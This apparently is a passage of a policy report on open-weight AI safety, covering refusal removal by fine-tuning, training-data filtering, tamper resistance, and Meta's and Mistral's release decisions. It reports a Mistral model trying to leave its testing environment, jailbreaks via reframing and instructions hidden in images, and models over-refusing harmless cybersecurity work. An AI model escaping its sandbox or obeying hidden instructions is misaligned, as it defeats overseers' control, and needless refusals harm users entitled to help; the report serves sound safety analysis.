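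The reassuring finding also depended on how capable gpt-oss was. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the "High" level. They warn developers not to rely on marginal risk alone, since small increases can add up over successive releases.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations, released between January and October 2025, and found that only the documents for gpt-oss described attempts to retrain the model for harm. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes such tests as uncommon.

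### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer whose model does too well on such a test could try to build one that never learned the dangerous material. Retraining removes refusals easily because the model still has the knowledge. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, one on the complete training data and the others on filtered versions. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading open models. The researchers searched every document for a list of terms connected with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. For the final phase of training, a gentler version passed the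 flagged documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, rather than asking them how to make a weapon. The questions, such as how certain viruses mutate, are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. These tests can mislead, because a model may guess the answer from its form. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the choices.

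On the harder format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) of this training. The best protections added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Those protections also broke down quickly under training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

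Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model that can search the web could find such papers itself. Circuit breaking, a protection added after training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, largely prevented the filtered models from using the summaries. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the information, none of the protections worked.

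How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the paper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model that has to look everything up gives an attacker limited help, since the attacker could have run the same search. Casper and colleagues add that experts are better than laypeople at finding answers to specialist questions online, and that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. An attacker who can find a paper but not understand it would still benefit from a model that can explain it. A vaccine researcher can get round the filter in the same way and would benefit too.

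Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it may seem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless questions and documents used in the experiment, and a dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. The difficulty of getting this material could stop an amateur but is unlikely to stop a state with its own weapons scientists.

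OpenAI had much less success with a milder approach. It filtered some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model that has seen half the papers on a subject may still have seen enough to learn it. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's claim that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could do afterwards.

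Filtering seems to suit specialised knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training data, but it may not work for other dangers. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found no comparable benefit, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing examples does not prevent a model from being abusive or complying with a harmful request because neither requires precise knowledge. Filtering may also fail for hacking, where tests of open models have produced some of the most worrying results. Attackers need much of the same knowledge about software as programmers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can remove what helps attackers and keep what the others need.

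Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers data filtering a state-of-the-art way to keep a model harmless after others have modified it. It also suggests that developers share their filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since none of them benefits from training on it. Sharing would particularly help small laboratories that have no biologist to build a filter. Nobody has yet shown publicly that the strong result for a 6.9-billion-parameter model also holds for one as capable as the leading open models.

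### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to protect a model after it has learned the dangerous material. Some use "unlearning", which trains the model to suppress its knowledge of a subject. Others expose it to simulated tampering during training so that later tampering has less effect.

Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these methods fail after several hundred training steps when other researchers test them, although their developers often report that a model withstood thousands of hostile training examples. Stronger resistance has also tended to reduce models' knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat these protections.

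Protecting open weights is difficult partly because the developer has to choose a protection before publication, while attackers can examine it on their own machines and keep trying until something works. The developer won't see the failed attempts and can't respond to the successful one. Researchers also disagree about how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each study chooses its own attacks and measures. It provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including some with special protections. Common tests should at least make it harder for developers to advertise protections they have tested only against weak attacks.

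Since enough retraining can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues think these methods can at most make harmful retraining burdensome. That might deter someone acting on impulse. But as with refusals, if the first person to break the protection shares the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

### Staged release, gated downloads and licences

A developer can also keep control for longer by releasing the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Until it publishes the weights in the last stage, it can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards or call off the release. One stage could be a fine-tuning service on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would probably not want to restrict users' training examples much, because it would be trying to see how people might misuse the model once they had the weights.

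Staged release reveals problems that appear within weeks or months among the people who have access. It is less likely to reveal what a patient criminal will do two years later, and after the final stage the developer has no more control than if it had published everything on the first day. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documents for the ten popular models they examined, although some developers may have used it without reporting it.

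Engineers have proposed arrangements between closed and open release. A developer could release most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model. But the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers can already reconstruct small missing portions of small models. Nobody knows how much of a large model the developer would have to hold back to prevent this. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's help, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion. Under either arrangement, users could not run the complete model themselves, so they would not have open weights in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements as possible steps towards a full release.

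A gated download requires people to register or apply before they can get the files. The biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter are available this way. A gate puts off casual users and gives the developer a list of everyone who asked for access. If the developer approves only a small group, the gate works much like a stage in a staged release. But a single person who passes the files on can make the gate irrelevant, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

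A licence sets out what users may do with a model. BLOOM's weights, code and data can be downloaded, for example, but its licence restricts how people may use the model. A company with assets and a reputation to protect will usually take such terms seriously, and a developer that discovers a breach can go to court. Someone planning a cyberattack is already prepared to commit a serious crime, so they will hardly worry about breaking a licence. The developer may also never discover the breach, although better ways to trace which model another was built from would help.

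Licences can also hinder safety research. Casper and colleagues report that some major open developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Advocates claim outside scrutiny as one of the main benefits of openness, so a developer that discourages it weakens its own case.

### Duties to outsiders

Whether external obligations still work depends largely on when the developer must meet them. A law can require an audit or a published risk assessment before release, and an open developer can comply as fully as a closed one. Bengio and colleagues say that open models need additional tests because attackers can retrain them. After release, a duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would apply only to the developer's own service and platforms that the law can reach.

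Liability is harder to settle. Suppose a French company publishes a model, a programmer in another country removes its refusals, and a third person uses the altered version to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open models for harmful purposes. A court could still hold the French company responsible if it released the model without reasonable tests. This would give developers a reason to be careful before publication, since they can't change every copy afterward.

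### What an open developer can still decide

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control the copies, but before then it can test the model, filter its training data, or decide not to release it. A developer that believes in openness can do all three without contradiction unless it has promised to publish every model whatever the tests show. In that case, defenders could still learn from the tests what was coming, but the results could not affect the release.

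Casper and colleagues want a mix of open and closed models. They think publishing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. They don't say which models belong in which group, and a developer has to judge that from imperfect tests. Withholding a safe model is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

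## Which models does Meta release openly, and which does it withhold?

Since April 2026, Meta has kept its strongest models on its own servers and published the weights of weaker ones. Before that, it published the weights of its main language models, the Llama series, but withheld some other work.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 2 for free in July 2023, while its biggest competitors kept their models closed. According to The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023), the licence required companies with more than 700 million users to pay a fee and barred everyone from using Llama to train other models. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research lab, said the company was balancing the benefits of sharing against possible costs to its business. When her researchers did not know what harm a piece of work could do, they released it to a smaller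 group.

Meta was similarly cautious in June 2024 with Chameleon, a family of models that handle both text and images. It released versions that produce only text and withheld the image generator, saying that risks remained, according to The Hindu's *Meta announces launch of 4 new AI models for multi-modal, multi-media results*.

When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools, Meta replied that its acceptable use policy forbade this. *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an article in Transformer, called the reply meaningless because Meta had no way to cut off anyone's access. The article also noted that Llama's separate safety filter was an optional download. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26 per cent of the time, and they expected whoever deployed the model to add guardrails.

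Under its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model rated "critical" risk and would not release one rated "high" risk. Both ratings depended mainly on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe could not happen without the model.

Two months later Meta released Llama 4, which did poorly on independent tests and damaged the company's reputation, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). Meta released no language model for the next year, not even Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had already previewed. Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI division under Alexandr Wang, whom he hired as chief AI officer through a $14.3 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta needed to be careful about what it open-sourced. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be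 ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) interpreted this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to become less open.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new team's first model, on 8 April 2026 without open weights. People could use it in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website, but only selected partners had API access. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

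### How Meta's framework treats open release

Meta dates the second version of its framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, to 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new version drops the "do not release" instruction for models rated "high" risk. Meta may release such a model if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and it may continue developing a model rated "critical" if it can bring the risks within acceptable levels.

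Meta also made it easier for a model to be rated "high". A model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning it could be a material factor even if other factors matter more. But the rating no longer determines whether Meta releases a model. Muse Spark might not have counted as "high" under the old definition, so the timing doesn't show that Meta rewrote the rules to release it.

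Meta begins with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works out how each could happen. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills gains enough scientific ability to do complex chemical or biological work. Staff test a version of the model without safeguards to see whether it could contribute to any of the scenarios, and Wang and the director of alignment and risk assign a rating. If the rating is "high", engineers add safeguards and staff test them against the kinds of attacker the planned release would face.

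For a closed release, Meta assumes that attackers can send requests to the model and use the most effective known methods of bypassing its refusals. For an open release, it assumes that they can also retrain the model. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it promises to train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most capability anyone could get out of it. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss.

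In hacking, for example, staff start with simple exercises such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, it counts as provisionally "high". Meta cannot release it until staff have tested it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off alarms. Before an open release, they must also test what the model can do after fine-tuning.

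Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models available through an API. Meta accepts the same risk in each case, but the standard is harder for an open model to meet because it has to do so without the safeguards on Meta's servers.

### The Muse Spark safety report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, assesses the closed model as used in Meta AI. Muse Spark scored substantially above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on steps that tend to hold attackers back, such as acquiring, producing and delivering a chemical or biological agent. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to at least one scenario without safeguards, so it judged that the model likely reached "high"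 risk. It rated the risk remaining with safeguards as "moderate or lower".

Meta supported the lower rating with two refusal tests. Muse Spark scored 98.0 per cent on BioTIER, which covers information that could help someone develop biological weapons, and 99.4 per cent on a test about chemical agents. Meta's framework gives an example of acceptable BioTIER scores as at least 80 per cent, and 40 per cent when testers use a typical range of tricks to get round the refusals.

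However, Meta ran both refusal tests on the deployed system, including the product's instructions to the model and its protections against misuse, so the scores don't show how often the weights alone would refuse. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 per cent on BioTIER and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4, but Meta tested both through their APIs, without any extra protections that their developers might add in their own apps. This difference in testing makes Muse Spark look better by comparison.

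The protections around a model can add many refusals to those trained into its weights. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, Muse Spark by itself refused 11.0 per cent of the time, while Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3 per cent. The extra refusals were a drawback for users.

In July, Meta reported similar refusal scores of 97.7 and 99.8 per cent for Muse Spark 1.1. It listed them under the name it otherwise used for the model without system-level guardrails. If it tested that version, refusal training probably accounts for nearly all the refusals. But someone with the weights could still remove the refusals. Meta said it left malicious fine-tuning out of its April tests because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

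Meta also relied on systems that detect and deter people who repeatedly try to misuse the model, and on long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. It described these measures only in general terms to avoid weakening them. None of them would apply to downloaded copies.

The assessment was also incomplete in a way that matters for open release, because Meta postponed a full study of whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group develop a new biological weapon. Meta had focused on the dangers most relevant to a model available only in its own products, and promised the study when a later deployment called for it.

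The April report therefore gives some support for releasing Muse Spark in Meta AI, but very little for publishing its weights.

### What could justify Muse Spark Open?

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. It had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier, with no plan to open it, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta expected to publish the weights within a few weeks. Meta released them on 15 October, about nine weeks after its promise, as Muse Spark Open.

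Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta worked with Apple to run it on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. People who can afford the computers don't need a company to host the model, so nobody else has to see what they ask it.

Muse Spark 1.2 probably reached "high" risk before safeguards, at least in biology and chemistry. Muse Spark 1.1 reached that level in July, and under its framework Meta presumes that a model with only minor changes has the same rating as its predecessor and needs at least equivalent safeguards. The danger from hacking is less clear. Between April and July, Muse Spark's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, rose from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. But Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time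 on CyScenarioBench, a harder test on which GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent.

The extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open should help if a business runs the model without adding its own filters. Under Meta's framework, though, the company also has to consider attackers who retrain the model. It would need evidence that the safety training survives retraining, or that the model is of little use to an attacker even without its refusals.

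The first kind of evidence would be surprising, because outside researchers have quickly broken such protections. The second is more plausible if Meta removed dangerous knowledge from the open version. Meta says it already filters its models' training data, but Muse Spark still reached "high" risk, so the open version would have needed stricter filtering or another way to remove the knowledge.

In its framework, Meta promises an updated safety report when a model moves from closed to open release. It is not clear whether Meta has published one for Muse Spark Open. An outsider would need to know what the model could do after Meta tried to retrain it to cause harm, and whether Meta completed the study of new biological weapons.

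Meta could also argue that the release added little marginal risk. In April it had compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name, on the tasks that tend to hold attackers back. One of them did about as well:

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best-scoring open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

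An attacker could already have downloaded that model. The Arabic news site Arab 48 also reported in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test on which the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had scored 85.

These comparisons are a reasonable defence of the release, but they don't fit well with Meta's own rules. Under its framework, Meta considers whether a catastrophe would be possible without general-purpose AI, and in the hacking scenarios it compares the attacker's costs with those in a world without frontier AI. By that standard, a dangerous model doesn't become safer because someone else has published another. Meta does have some discretion, since it also considers tests of comparable models when judging the remaining risk and weighs the benefits of a release.

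The licence does little to prevent misuse. Developers can modify the model and use it to train smaller ones, which Llama 2's licence did not allow. But a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can offer the model as a paid service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This protects Meta's income from large hosting companies. Meta could use the agreements to require hosts to filter requests and ban abusive customers, but that would not affect someone running the model at home.

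### Why Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed

Shortly before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through an API, at the same price as Claude Opus 5.5. Only subscribers to Meta's coding service can use Muse Wonder Full.

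Meta says in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it trained the models to refuse to help with harmful acts while still helping developers find flaws in their own code. It refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a new version of its rules or a new name for them, and promises a full safety report soon. Because that report was not out at launch, outsiders could not tell how dangerous Meta thought the models were without safeguards.

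Wang says Meta keeps its best models closed for security and performance reasons. "Security" could mean protecting the public from misuse, protecting Meta's technology from competitors, or both. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* had earlier reported that Meta would at first release new models in closed form, both to manage safety risks and to protect their specifications. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang also expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. He would be pleased to see Chinese developers use Muse Spark Open, which suggests that he does not consider it dangerous in their hands.

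The simpler, commercial explanation is that Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder and would earn less if other companies could download the model and offer it more cheaply. Financial Express similarly argued that Meta uses Muse Spark Open's open weights to attract developers, while the revenue limit stops cloud companies from profiting freely from Meta's research.

The order of the releases fits this explanation well. Meta opened Muse Spark only once it had a better model to sell. It also decided to open Muse Spark 1.2 within five days of launching it as a closed model, which seems too short a time to learn much about the model's dangers. But the nine weeks that followed gave Meta time for the extra safety training, which a company that cared only about sales might have skipped. A company can also have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold its newest model, which is usually its most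 valuable and its most capable of harm.

Keeping Muse Wonder closed only partly contradicts Zuckerberg's argument for openness. He objects most strongly to labs that keep powerful models for themselves, whereas Meta lets people pay to use this one. But they cannot inspect its weights or run it without Meta's permission, so they get less of the independence he says people should have.

### Who decides what to release

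Under the April framework, Wang or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Wang supervises the director and leads the team that builds the models, so he has an interest in releasing models whose risks he is supposed to judge. The board of directors had only a general duty to oversee whether Meta's products complied with its rules and the law.

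In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. This could matter most for open models, because the directors could, for example, require staff to publish the results of retraining tests before releasing any weights. They could also restore the old rule against releasing "high" models or make an exception for closed ones.

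The directors will still depend on Meta's staff for most of what they know about a model, unless they hire their own experts. They are independent of the company's management but are not outsiders, as an auditor or regulator would be. If they approve criteria that only Meta can see, the public will have little idea whether the change has made releases safer.

### Where Meta's openness gave way

Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies of its open models (Llama, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open), ban people from using them, or force updates. It relied partly on monitoring and deterrence when it rated the closed Muse Spark "moderate or lower", and it can still use both for Muse Wonder.

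Despite its commitment to openness, Meta has at various points tested the Muse models, filtered their training data, trained them to refuse some requests, and delayed a release. It has also withheld some models entirely, including Chameleon's image generator in 2024 and, later, Muse Wonder, so its commitment to openness has never meant publishing everything.

It is harder to say how dangerous a model has to be before Meta keeps it closed. From February 2025 to April 2026, Meta's written policy was that it would not release a model rated "high" risk in any form. Now a "high" rating alone is not enough to keep a model closed, because the decision depends on whether safeguards can reduce the risk for the kind of release Meta plans. Muse Spark was rated "high" before safeguards and stayed closed, but Muse Spark Open probably came from a model in the same category.

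So far, Meta has set aside its openness for its most capable and valuable models. What it does with Muse Wonder once it has a better model will help show whether danger or money matters more in that decision. If Meta then publishes the weights without showing that they are safe to give to people who can retrain them, the commercial explanation will look stronger. Wang's security explanation will be easier to believe if Meta keeps the model closed and publishes test results that show why.

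## Which safeguards does Mistral leave to those who use its models?

Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests and screens requests on its own service, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to supply their own filters and monitoring. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has argued since 2023 that the people who build applications should be responsible for making them safe.

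### The programming-language argument

Mensch made the argument at a conference in October 2023, a week after Mistral released its first model. He called a model "middleware", software on which developers build other software, and compared it to a programming language, which people can use to write both useful programs and malware. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he concluded that the developers who use a model, not the start-ups that build it, must make sure it is safe.

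A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot knows who its customers are and which wrong answers could cost them money, but Mistral knows neither when it trains the model. A tool for crime novelists also needs to produce descriptions of violence that a homework helper should block, so no single filter suits both. On a podcast, Mensch called leaving safeguards to application makers a "product safety" approach, according to a summary on TubeGraph. He wanted regulators to pressure application makers, who would then pressure the developers of the models they use.

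Other opponents of rules for models worried about cost. According to a statement that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, the developer of a model, like the developer of a web browser or calculator, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. On this view, if the law made such developers liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general tools. Mistral was a young company that had hired its first employee in June 2023, so it had an interest in avoiding that outcome.

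### Mistral and the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, was close to Mensch's view. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the proposal regulated AI by use, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. After the appearance of general-purpose models that could support thousands of applications, lawmakers considered duties for the models themselves.

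In a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch objected to regulating language models. He wrote that governments ban malware and strengthen networks but don't regulate the programming language C, and that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified treating them differently. He also opposed compulsory tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to TubeGraph, Mistral already ran such tests and could cope with the rule, but Mensch thought testing a model could not show whether the products built on it were safe.

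The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, disagreed. It argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that a model's training data and design affect every product built on it, whatever the builders do, and that some testing cannot be done on the application alone. The results on data filtering support this, since only the company that trains a model can keep dangerous biology papers out of its training data. In a similar debate in Canada, a witness told parliamentarians that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so regulating them one by one would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to openparliament.ca.

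Mensch lost much of this argument, and the AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. He had softened by March of that year, when he told Bertuzzi (2025) that the law was premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state". Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice.

The think tank CERRE (2025) has proposed a compromise. Before a product goes on sale, one company, such as the provider of the finished system, could carry the main responsibility. After that, everyone involved would share information about problems. This would work well for the bank and its chatbot, but a criminal with a downloaded model has no reason to share information.

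### From Mistral 7B to optional filters

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 without moderation mechanisms. It later added a moderation service and guardrails that customers could choose to use. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an analysis of the documentation for a 2026 model, Mistral still assigns responsibility for safety to the businesses that deploy the model.

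Builders can add refusals to a Mistral model themselves, but the model may then refuse many harmless requests too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on sample replies to harmful requests. Some replies only refused, some only explained what was wrong with the request, and some did both. A version of Mistral 7B trained on the combined replies complied with 3 per cent of harmful requests, but answered only about half of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

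The choice of replies made a large difference. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 512 replies that did both, it answered 37 per cent of those harmless questions. With 512 explanations alone, it answered about 70 per cent and still complied with no more than 4 per cent of the harmful requests. This partly supports Mensch, because a competent builder can add refusals with a few hundred examples. But a less careful builder could end up with a chatbot that refuses many of its customers' harmless questions, and every builder has to repeat work that Mistral could do once.

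Mistral's newer models refuse more by default, though not reliably. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests of six models from December 2025 to spring 2026. All six failed to refuse harmful requests after a simple change of framing. The tests were not peer-reviewed.

In May 2025, the AI security company Enkrypt AI reported worse results for two Mistral models that can process images. It used 500 prompts and found the models up to 60 times as likely as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce content about the sexual exploitation of children, according to DigitalToo's *Mistral AI enfrenta graves riesgos éticos en sus modelos de IA* (2025). Alarming results are good for Enkrypt's business, and the 60-fold figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Euronews (2025) reported that the harmful answers came from instructions hidden in image files,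 which developers would miss if they filtered only the user's text.

Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy" on child safety. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to preventive measures in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. This commitment is sensible, but it is an exception to Mensch's argument, because nobody expects the designers of a programming language to prevent child abuse. If a model's developer has a duty to prevent this harm, Mensch needs some other reason why it has no similar duty to prevent a biological attack.

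### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral took many more precautions before releasing Large 4 than it had for Mistral 7B. From 6 October it offered a preview through its API, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Selected cybersecurity companies and government bodies could test a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had expected and prevented this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

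Mistral had planned to publish the weights on 27 October and did so two days later, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Before the release, it gave the model three more weeks of training, which it said improved the model's coding and defensive cybersecurity. Unless Mistral kept updating the testers' version, they examined a slightly different model from the one people can now download.

Mistral says the published model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests, more than any other open model. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes this as an average over three tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), but news.at describes it as the rate for requests about cyberattacks. It therefore isn't clear how much the figure covers besides hacking. Mistral does not appear to have published a worst-case test of a retrained version like the one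 OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. It tells teams that run the model themselves to add their own protections. According to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, Mistral promised to describe its safety tests, but it is unclear whether it has published the outside testers' findings. According to news.at, Mistral also does not say in its documents whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act.

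The licence, a modified version of the MIT licence, lets people retrain the model and use it commercially. Companies that want to sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Mistral. Mistral could use that agreement to require filters, as Meta could with Muse Spark Open. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight graphics processors, so many people will probably depend on one of these companies to run the model, though a criminal gang could rent the processors itself.

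### When the attacker builds the application

Mensch's argument works when the person building the application wants it to be safe. Someone who downloads Large 4 to write ransomware is also building an application, and will not add a filter. Other builders cannot stop that person, however carefully they protect their own products.

In 2023 he proposed banning the malware and strengthening the networks. This works fairly well for C because a criminal who uses C still has to know how to write malware. A model that can find a security hole and write the code to exploit it supplies much of that skill, so more people may be able to commit the crime the law is meant to deter.

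Mistral's best reply is that refusals also stop defenders. To fix a security hole, an engineer often has to prove that it is real by exploiting it. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that the filters on closed models block this work while attackers get round them. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports tests of the preview by the company Artificial Analysis that give this some support. In one of the three, CyberGym, a model reproduces a real vulnerability and then repairs it.

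| Model | CyberGym | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 preview (since opened) | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | 79% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 78% | 57% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 1% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 0% | 63% | 37% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined some of the CyberGym tasks. They beat Large 4 on the other two tests, so their lower CyberGym scores almost certainly reflect refusals and not a lack of skill. An engineer trying to repair a hospital's software would have found Large 4 much more useful. But GPT-6 Luna, which is also closed, scored nearly as well as Large 4, so a developer can allow this kind of work without publishing its model's weights.

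Large 4 will exploit security holes for its users, which also helps attackers. On its own API, Mistral can reserve greater freedom for customers it trusts, as it did with the testers, but everyone who downloads the model gets the same version.

Mistral could add that the marginal risk was probably low. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was already available to download and scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' overall cybersecurity index, compared with 50 for the Large 4 preview.

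### Independence from American and Chinese suppliers

Mistral also argues that Europe should not depend on foreign companies for AI. This argument became more persuasive in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, iXBT reported. Mistral says losing access to a model during a cyberattack can itself be a security risk, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told Journal du Net that some customers could not use closed models to defend themselves because they had little or no access to them. Stock said a model would be much harder to cut off once copies of its weights were all over the internet.

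He is right, but for the same reason Mistral cannot cut off a ransomware gang.

A European hospital could have much of this independence without a public release. Mistral already gives some customers copies of weights that it has not published. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* call these weights "highly confidential" and require customers to protect them and report any leak. With such a copy, the hospital could keep using the model during a trade dispute. But it would need Mistral's approval and a contract, and Stock wants everyone to have these defences, including organisations that Mistral would never deal with directly.

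Open weights can also make a foreign model safer to depend on. In August 2026 Mistral began offering its customers GLM-5.3, made by Z.AI in Beijing. Z.AI cannot take back the weights it has published, but Mistral still depends on the company for new versions. Mistral also depends on American suppliers, since it trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips.

### What Mistral keeps closed

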